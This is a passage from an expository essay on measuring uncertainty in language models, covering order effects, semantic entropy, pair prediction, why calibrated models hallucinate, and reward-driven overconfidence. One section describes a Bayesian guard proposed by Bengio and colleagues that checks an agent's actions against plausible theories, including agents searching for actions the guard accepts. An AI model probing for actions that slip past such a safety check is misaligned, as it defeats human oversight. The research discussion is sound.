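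Chlon and colleagues trace the effect of order to the *positional encoding*, the part of a transformer's input that marks each token's position. They changed the position numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 so that every example in the prompt appeared to be in the same place. On a Bayesian prediction task, the variance between orders fell by a factor of about 21. In a control task where the first example mattered more than the others, the same change raised the log loss from 0.12 to 0.66 (in natural logarithms), because it removed information the model needed.

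The researchers also trained small transformers from scratch on coin tosses. Without a positional encoding, the order of the tosses had no effect on the predictions beyond rounding error. Each of four common encodings produced a small effect. This shows that an encoding can make predictions depend on order, but the researchers had designed the network without one so that order couldn't matter. Most language models process each token using only that token and the ones before it, so order matters even without an encoding.

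How much sensitivity to order worsens predictions varies a lot across practical tasks. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's log loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212. The averaged predictions got 359 questions wrong, and the model got 319 of those wrong in every order. When the model answered factual questions from a set of evidence passages, averaging over the order of the passages reduced its log loss by 0.104 per token. The reduction for Llama-3.1-8B was less than a tenth of that.

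### The same question a hundred times

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) test the martingale property on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where they can read the probability of every answer directly. They instruct a model to write a list of 100 answers to one question, drawing each answer from its own probabilities. In an example with Llama-3.1-8B and a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the average prediction shifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then stabilised.

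The researchers found two ways to reduce the early drift. One is to ask the question in the normal way a few times and put those *seed answers* at the start of the list. The other is to fine-tune the model to match its prediction for an early position in the list to its average prediction for a position up to five answers later. Fine-tuning reduced the drift more than seed answers did, and using both worked best. The results were similar for OLMo-3-7B, and seed answers also helped an OLMo model with 32 billion weights.

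Kim and colleagues point out that the average can stay stable even when the martingale property fails, because predictions might rise after some histories and fall after others. They therefore also measured the drift after particular histories of up to eight answers, and found the same improvement.

The meaning of a martingale posterior is less clear in this setting. The model is instructed to draw each answer independently of its earlier ones. If a model that gives A 60% followed this instruction exactly, every run would settle at 60% A, and the spread across runs would be zero however little evidence the model had. If it instead treated its first answer as reliable information, 60% of the runs would repeat A forever and the rest would repeat B, giving the largest possible spread. Both versions have the martingale property. They differ in the same way as the fair coin and the trick coin,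 but here the difference comes from how the model responds to the instruction, so the spread isn't a trustworthy measure of how much evidence the model has.

### Real data and generated data

All three groups agree that language models aren't exact Bayesian predictors of exchangeable data. Falck and colleagues treat this departure from Bayesian prediction as decisive, since exact Bayesian learning doesn't allow it. Chlon and colleagues ask only how much worse it makes the model's predictions. Kim and colleagues think artificial tasks exaggerate the problem, and that with ordinary questions it mostly goes away after a few answers.

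Part of the disagreement comes from whether real or generated data follow each prediction. Chlon and colleagues score each prediction after real observations, whereas Falck and colleagues and Kim and colleagues let the model continue from its own output. Suppose 25 of 50 patients have recovered, and a network always predicts the observed share plus 5 percentage points, so it now predicts 55%. If the true recovery rate is 50%, each prediction has an extra loss of about 0.007 bits, less than Qwen2.5's extra loss on the coins. Real patients keep the observed share near 50%, so the network's prediction stays near 55%. But if the network generates the next 450 patients' outcomes itself, each excess recovery raises the share and therefore later predictions. The expected share rises to about 61%, and the network's expected prediction to about 66%.

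A network can therefore have low log loss on real data even if its predictions drift seriously or depend noticeably on order. Chlon and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much predictions can differ between orders for a given loss. At 0.02 bits per prediction, the limit allows a typical difference of about 17 percentage points.

The argument of Chlon and colleagues seems right for someone who uses a model to predict the next real observation. The test of Falck and colleagues is relevant for the drug company, which wants to generate half a trial. It also matters for anyone who wants to estimate epistemic uncertainty from long runs, because that method depends on what the model does with its own output.

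### Coherent predictions can be wrong

Exact Bayesian prediction requires the martingale property only when the hypotheses treat the items as independent draws from one unchanging source and the predictor updates on each item by Bayes' rule. A Bayesian who thinks the source may change over time can make different predictions for tomorrow and next year.

Even where the conditions hold, coherent predictions can be inaccurate. If a model gives "1848" a 90% probability every time it is asked for the clergyman's birth year, regardless of its earlier answers, its predictions are coherent because they never change. The year may still be wrong. The martingale posterior then has no spread, which would wrongly indicate that no epistemic uncertainty is left.

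Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning method has the same limitation, because its training objective compares the model's predictions with each other and never with the correct answers. A model that assigned probability 1 to A on every question would have a training loss of zero. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on 200 CommonsenseQA questions, each with five possible answers. Log loss is calculated with natural logarithms.

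| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 78% | 0.107 | 3.04 |
| List of answers, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 | 1.52 |
| List of answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuned model, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 | 0.79 |

Without seed answers, the lists stabilised but were right far less often than ordinary answers. The long instructions, which include sample lists of letters, may have influenced the model. Five seed answers restored accuracy and reduced drift but increased calibration error. Fine-tuning then reduced calibration error to the lowest value in the table. It didn't make the model more accurate than when it answered once, which is consistent with a method that adds no information about the questions.

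The improvement in log loss is large, but the starting point was very poor. Giving each of the five answers a probability of 20% would have scored 1.61, about half the loss of the ordinary answers, so almost any method that made the model less confident would have helped. The comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, which needs far less computation.

On TinyMMLU, a set of 100 MMLU questions, fine-tuning also reduced the drift. With one seed answer, it lowered the calibration error from 0.154 to 0.123 but raised log loss from 1.05 to 2.21. Kim and colleagues accept that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for valid Bayesian inference, and that reducing violations of it doesn't by itself make a model well calibrated.

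## Estimating confidence in a model's answers

A coherent model can still be wrong about the clergyman's birth year, so a user who reads "1848" needs an estimate of how likely that year is to be right. Developers can base this estimate on the model's token probabilities, on repeated answers, on other models or on the model's own assessment of its answer. Each method captures a different part of the Bayesian ideal.

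### Adding up the wordings

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a model gives "18" a probability of 0.5 and then "48" a probability of 0.4, the text "1848" has a probability of 0.2.

An answer usually has many wordings, though. Suppose the model gives 0.25 to "1852", 0.20 to "1848", 0.15 to "In 1848" and 0.10 to "He was born in 1848". The most probable text is "1852", but the most probable year is 1848, with a total of 0.45. A sentence-length answer has too many wordings to list. Some developers instead use the average log probability per token, so that answers don't score badly just for being long. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the text has a probability of 0.35 but a per-token average of 0.9, which isn't the probability of either the text or the answer.

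Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem, because the developer can read the probabilities of the letters and rescale them to sum to 1. Chlon and colleagues point out that this is valid only if the developer also reports the probability outside the list. Let $b$ be a reference distribution over the listed answers, $\bar q$ the model's rescaled distribution, and $M$ the total probability the model gave to the list before rescaling. The model's extra log loss is then

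$$\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) - \log_2 M$$

If the letters receive only 0.4 in total, the second term adds 1.32 bits that the rescaled figures hide.

Confidence is also harder to estimate when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Once the reasoning has reached "so he was born in 1848", the model will give the final "1848" a probability near 1. The probability of the answer is an average over all the reasoning texts the model might have written, and the only practical way to estimate it is to run the model several times.

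Even an exact answer probability measures only what the model outputs, which is not the probability that the answer is true.

### Asking the same question ten times

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample several answers from a model to the same question and group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is "What is the capital of France?" They use another language model, or a smaller program trained for the purpose, to judge whether one answer implies another. The *semantic entropy* is the entropy of the probability distribution over the groups.

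Suppose ten answers about the clergyman split 6, 3 and 1 between 1848, 1852 and 1839. The semantic entropy is

$$-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 1.3 \text{ bits}$$

If all ten answers are 1848, the entropy is 0, whether or not he was born in that year. Farquhar and colleagues say they aim to detect *confabulations*, meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and not errors that the model learned from its training text and repeats every time.

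They tested models with 7 to 70 billion weights on trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and arithmetic problems. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. For entropy over exact wordings the figure was 69%, and for guessing it would have been 50%. But the grouping can fail. When some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998, the method treated them as different meanings and raised a false alarm.

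For long texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little else online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and asked GPT-4 those questions afresh. Claims that GPT-4 did not reproduce were more often false. This method detected false claims better than asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true.

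Semantic entropy estimates the total entropy of a forecast without splitting it into epistemic and aleatoric parts, so a prompt with thousands of correct answers, such as "Name a Victorian clergyman", would score very high. Ten samples are also few, since a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.9 will repeat it ten times in a row 35% of the time. The samples should come from separate requests, because Kim and colleagues found that a model's probabilities drift when it lists its answers one after another.

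The models in that study date from 2023 or earlier. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simpler check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether the two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers.

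A small calculation shows why both numbers fall. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 30%. With the check, it is right 49% of the time, wrong 9% of the time and gives no answer the other 42%. On a test that counts only correct answers, its score drops from 0.70 to 0.49. If each error subtracts 3 points, its score rises from −0.20 to 0.22. Agreement between samples therefore still carries information in recent models, and whether it is worth acting on depends on how serious a mistake is.

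### Asking several models

Averaging over a language model's original weights would require several pretraining runs. Users can get a rough substitute by asking models from different companies the same question. Kalai and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and anyone who compared the answers would have noticed that they disagreed.

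In Bayesian terms, disagreement between different companies' models is disagreement between hypotheses, so it should indicate epistemic uncertainty. But the companies train on much of the same text and use similar designs, so their models are far from independent draws from a posterior. When Kalai and colleagues asked for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly as DeepSeek-V3. These models all read text in tokens instead of letters, which may explain the shared weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. So although disagreement is a useful warning, agreement between today's best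 models is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if their errors were independent.

### The model's own estimate

Another approach is to show the model its answer and ask whether it is true. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They measured the probability the model gave to the token "True", which they called P(True). This measure worked better when the model also saw several of its other answers to the same question. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The models could partly do this for new kinds of questions, but their predictions there were poorly calibrated.

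Farquhar and colleagues later compared P(True) with semantic entropy. P(True) ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 70% of the time, while semantic entropy did so 79% of the time. P(True) seemed to improve with model size. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict errors from a model's internal state, but it performed worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than its training examples.

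These methods try to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, which is what a user wants to know. Like Solomonoff's scheme for questions and answers, they need examples whose answers someone has checked. Good results on those examples don't guarantee good results on unfamiliar kinds of question.

A user can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard academic questions, requires a stated confidence with each answer, and leading models of early 2025 had calibration errors above 70 percentage points. But the exam's makers had removed questions that leading models could answer. If a perfectly calibrated model is 90% sure of each of 1,000 answers, about 100 will be wrong, and the model will look wildly overconfident to someone who sees only those. The exam shows that stated confidence doesn't identify the hardest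 questions, but it exaggerates how overconfident models are on ordinary ones.

Abstaining is a cruder way for a model to express uncertainty, and newer models do it more often. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini had slightly lower accuracy but made far fewer errors, because it often declined to answer.

### Weighing written explanations

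A model can also propose hypotheses for a user to weigh. In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write six possible rules for each small grid puzzle in a set. They scored each rule by multiplying its simplicity, based on the number of tokens in its description, by the share of grid cells it predicted correctly. They then used the scores as weights to average the rules' predictions.

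The researchers report that this method spread probability more evenly than ordinary Bayesian averaging, which concentrated on a few rules that might be flawed. They count this as better calibration, but the formula makes an even spread almost inevitable. If one rule predicts all 75 training cells and another predicts 60, their accuracy scores differ by a factor of only 1.25. A Bayesian who expects a tenth of the cells to be wrong at random, with ten possible colours, would favour the perfect rule by a factor of about $10^{28}$.

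The simplicity score also differs from Solomonoff's. It falls linearly from 1 for the shortest of the six rules to 0 for the longest, so the longest gets no weight even if it is the only one that fits. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that no weighting can help if GPT-4 never proposes the right rule.

### Predicting two answers at once

None of these methods can reliably distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that faces a question with several good answers. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) showed how to do this by changing the training data. They collected two independent answers to each question and trained the model to predict the pair.

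They compare the model to a student who can peek at a neighbour's paper. A student who knows the answer gains nothing by looking. If seeing one expert's answer changes the model's prediction of another's, the model was missing something about the question. The same test distinguishes the fair coin from the trick coin, because one toss of the trick coin reveals the next.

To make this exact, take all the questions that look the same to the model, and an answer $y$. Let $p$ be the probability that an expert gives $y$, which may vary from one of these questions to another. If the model is calibrated, its probability $q$ for $y$ is the average of $p$. The experts answer independently, so on any single question both give $y$ with probability $p^2$, and a calibrated model gives the pair the average of $p^2$. Let $q'$ be its probability that the second expert gives $y$ once it has seen the first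 do so. The probability of the pair is then $q\,q'$, and the variance of $p$ around the model's prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}[p^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^2 = q\,q' - q^2 = q\,(q' - q)$$

This variance is the model's expected squared error, and the developer can calculate it from the model's outputs $q$ and $q'$. It is 0 for a coin that the model knows to be fair, where both outputs are 0.5. For the trick coin, $q'$ is 1 and the variance is 0.25.

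A small variance also gives a confidence interval. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that $p$ differs from $q$ by more than $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ is at most $\beta$, where $V$ is the variance. If the model predicts 50% heads with a variance of 0.0005, at least 95% of such coins have a bias between 40% and 60%.

For long answers every probability is tiny, so Johnson and colleagues use the ratio $C = q/q'$ instead. It has a direct meaning. Call an answer a hallucination if no expert would ever give it, so that $p = 0$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that $(\mathbb{E}[p])^2$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$ times the share of questions with $p > 0$. That share is therefore at least

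$$\frac{q^2}{q\,q'} = \frac{q}{q'} = C$$

and the chance of a hallucination is at most $1 - C$. A system that answers only when $C$ is above 0.95 will hallucinate in at most 5% of its answers, provided that the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated.

Johnson and colleagues trained a small transformer to make true statements about the digits of π. Early digits came up often in training and late ones rarely. Asked about the 2,506th digit, which it had not learned, the model gave "That's spelled S E V E N" a probability of 0.0022. After the model saw an expert give the same answer, that probability rose to 0.0236, so $C$ was 0.09, which is about right for a guess among ten digits. For "That's an even number", the probability rose only from 0.025 to 0.048, so $C$ was about 0.53. Both answers start with low probabilities mainly because there are many ways to describe a digit, and dividing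 by $q'$ removes that effect.

### How well pair prediction works

The researchers sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit of $1 - C$. Filtering by $C$ let the model give more answers, with a lower rate of falsehoods, than filtering by answer probability or by agreement between samples. But the model was miscalibrated on a few malformed sentences, where $C$ was near 10,000 even though a calibrated model's $C$ can't exceed 1. The researchers therefore recommend rejecting answers whose $C$ is far above or below 1.

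They also tested image classifiers on photographs that more than 50 people had labelled. The classifiers had to predict what share of people would choose each label, then estimate the squared error of that prediction. A harder version added classes and scrambled the middle of each photograph. The table shows each method's average estimated error and average actual error, summed over classes. SNGP is a network designed to detect how far an input is from its training data.

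| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its predicted error didn't change. All its members had the same limitations, so they agreed on poor predictions. The ensemble matched the pair predictors in ordinary calibration, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

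In a third experiment, a transformer learned from experts who crossed a frozen lake and always knew which patch of ice was unsafe. The model was shown the unsafe patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, plain imitation would have led the model across the lake at random. The model trained on pairs of expert routes with the same unsafe patch, so it learned that one route carried information about the other. When the researchers rejected routes with $C$ more than 0.05 away from 1, the system kept to the safe path around the lake whenever the patch was hidden.

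### Where the pairs come from

Two independent answers to the same question provide information that single answers to any number of questions can't. Suppose a developer wants to measure the error of a 50% forecast for coins, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. With one toss $y$, the squared gap $(y - 0.5)^2$ is always 0.25, whatever the coin. With two tosses, the product $(y_1 - 0.5)(y_2 - 0.5)$ averages 0 for a fair coin, because independent noise cancels out, but is always 0.25 for a trick coin that always lands on the same side. Johnson and colleagues use such products to correct a model's error estimates for yes-or-no questions. The resulting intervals hold with high probability even if the model is badly calibrated, as long as the questions with paired answers resemble those the model will face.

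Most text contains only one answer to a question, or several that were copied from each other or from a shared source. Two biographies that both took 1848 from the same almanac would be useless as a pair. The developer also can't generate pairs by sampling the model twice, because the two samples are independent given the question. A network trained on them would learn that the first answer never helps to predict the second, and would output $C = 1$ for every question, including the one about the clergyman.

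The method also measures how far the model's predictions differ from the answers people supplied. If all experts share a mistake, a model that has learned it will get a $C$ of 1. The method gives no reliable warning about types of question that never appear in the training pairs.

Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs of answers for the later, smaller stage of training, where people write the answers anyway. That seems feasible for a medical or legal assistant. Their largest network had 85 million weights, so it is unclear whether calibration over pairs of long texts holds in large models. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the theory to any number of independent answers per question, which determine more about how $p$ varies than its variance alone.

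### Why a calibrated text predictor makes things up

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts text well must sometimes produce falsehoods, even if its training text contains none. Better calibration therefore can't be relied on to stop a model from inventing birth years.

The later version by Kalai and colleagues rests on a comparison with sorting true statements from false ones. Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible errors, with $|V|$ and $|E|$ members. Mix genuine training text and randomly chosen errors in equal parts, and label a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If this rule mislabels a share $m$ of the mixture, the model's own rate of errors satisfies

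$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the model's total probability for texts above the threshold and their real frequency.

The proof bounds the rule's two kinds of mistake and adds the bounds to get the inequality. Each error that the rule labels "valid" has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of errors mislabeled this way is at most the probability that the model produces one of them. The frequency of genuine text that the rule rejects is within $\delta$ of the total probability the model gives to everything the rule rejects. That total comes from the remaining errors and at most $|V|$ valid texts, each with probability no more than $1/|E|$.

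For a birthday that never appears in the training text, the bound is almost exact. A model with no information about the date gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The rule rejects every date, including the right one, so $m$ is one half and $\delta$ is zero. This gives a bound of 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

A model that answers every such question with "I don't know" makes no errors. But if people who write about birthdays always give a date, its $\delta$ is 1, and it predicts text very poorly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that falsehoods are inevitable only in a model that does nothing except predict text. A database of answers with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to every question it couldn't answer.

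The theorem is therefore not an argument against Bayesian ideals. An ideal predictor spreads low probabilities evenly over the clergyman's possible birth years, and a false statement can appear only when a program picks one year and prints it. A system could keep the calibrated probabilities and decline to answer because none exceeds 2%. Its confidence could still be accurate, although its output would no longer match the frequencies of human text.

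### What the later stages of training reward

Developers adjust models after pretraining, and the usual rewards encourage confident answers. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions will be right 52% of the time, while a model that always answers A will be right 60% of the time. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes a model towards giving A with probability 1, even though A has only a 60% chance of being right.

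Many developers limit the change by penalising the relative entropy between the new model and the original one. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of an answer, $r(y)$ its expected reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best new probability is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

With rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 and $\beta = 0.05$, the probability of A rises from 60% to 98.8%. The entropy of the answers falls from 0.97 bits to 0.09, although the model has learned nothing about the question. Judged by semantic entropy, the model would seem to have become more certain.

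The published evidence fits this account, though much of it is old. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences had lost calibration in the same way as GPT-4, but dividing its output scores by 2.5 fixed most of the problem. This suggests that the training had mainly made the probabilities more extreme without changing their order.

Tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance add to the pressure on models to guess. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues develop their earlier proposal to state the scoring rule in the question, which they now call an *open rubric*. The rule can give credit for abstaining, which is easier to explain than deducting points for errors. For a confidence threshold of 75%, abstaining earns 0.75 points and an error earns nothing. With an open rubric, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, because it could guess when the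 instructions included no penalty for guessing.

A stated threshold makes comparisons fairer, but it tests only whether confidence lies above or below one value. Mehul Damani and colleagues reward the confidence itself in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their models give an answer and a probability $c$ that it is right, and receive

$$\text{reward} = y - (c - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty is the Brier score. A model whose answer has a chance $p$ of being right does best by stating $c = p$, and then expects a reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model still has a reason to choose its best answer.

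Log loss in bits would not work here, because a model that honestly stated 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 on average, while one that deliberately answered wrong and stated zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning damaged calibration and that their reward improved it without reducing accuracy, including on types of questions that were not in the training set. So the overconfidence of post-trained models seems to come largely from the choice of reward, which developers can change.

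### A limit on the risk of an action

When an AI system takes actions, averaging over theories may hide a theory that predicts harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose checking each action against every theory that remains plausible, in order to put an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory, even though nobody can identify which theory is true.

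Evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. Let $w$ be that theory's prior probability and $P_t$ its posterior after $t$ observations. If the true theory generates the data, the expected value of $1/P_t$ never rises from one observation to the next. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 then implies that the chance of $1/P_t$ ever reaching $1/(\delta w)$ is at most $\delta$. So the true theory's posterior stays above $\delta w$ forever with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

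Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted theories and $\delta$ is 5%. With probability 95%, the true theory's posterior never falls to 0.00005. A guard program can take the highest probability of harm that any theory above that level gives to the proposed action. If the highest is 0.3%, the true risk is at most 0.3%. With the same 95% probability, this bound holds for all actions at all times, even if an agent has searched for actions that the guard will accept.

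The assumptions are demanding. The true theory has to be on the list, and somebody has to know a lower limit for its prior weight. The guard also needs exact posteriors, a precise definition of harm and the probability of harm under each theory. If the list is very large, almost any action will be disastrous according to some barely plausible theory, so the guard will block almost everything. Raising the threshold makes the guard less strict but weakens the guarantee.

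Bengio and colleagues tested such guards on a bandit problem in which too large a payoff causes an explosion. The problem is simple enough for a computer to work with the posterior directly. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop what he calls a "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate such probabilities with neural networks and have no goals of its own. Using neural networks reintroduces the approximation problem, because if a network's estimate of the posterior is slightly wrong on rare theories, as Li and Teng's results allow, it may drop the cautious theory that the guarantee depends on. The proposal makes clear what a Bayesian safety check would need, but those needs are far from met for systems on the scale of a language model.

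### Uncertainty in a conversation

Suppose two clergymen named Thomas Hill were born in 1848 and 1852, and a model has learned both dates. A user asks when Thomas Hill was born. Ten sampled answers split evenly between the two dates, so the semantic entropy is 1 bit. More training text wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, so it isn't epistemic by the common definition. It isn't a matter of chance either, because the user knows which man she means and would tell the model if it asked.

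Kirchhof and colleagues use cases of this kind to argue that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fits conversational systems badly, because users leave out information, change the task as they go and can answer the system's questions. They call for research on uncertainty from incomplete requests, on when a system should ask a follow-up question, and on ways to express doubt that are more informative than a percentage. For example, "1848, unless you mean the Thomas Hill from Leeds" is more useful than "1848, 50% confident".

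A Bayesian can reply that the user's intention is one more unknown, so the model should hold a probability for each Thomas Hill and average over them. The mutual information between the intention and the answer is 1 bit, so asking the user should remove 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer on average. If the user can't reply, that bit is irreducible. This fits Hüllermeier and Waegeman's view that the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is relative to a fixed problem, since each turn of a conversation changes the problem.

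Under this reply the mathematics still holds, but Kirchhof and colleagues are right about the practice. No estimate in common use represents the user's intention separately from the facts, and neither does pair prediction. If two experts get the ambiguous question and each picks one of the men at random, the first answer doesn't help predict the second. The model then gets a $C$ of 1 for both dates, which correctly indicates that it lacks none of the experts' knowledge, but the user still has an even chance of getting the wrong man's birth year.
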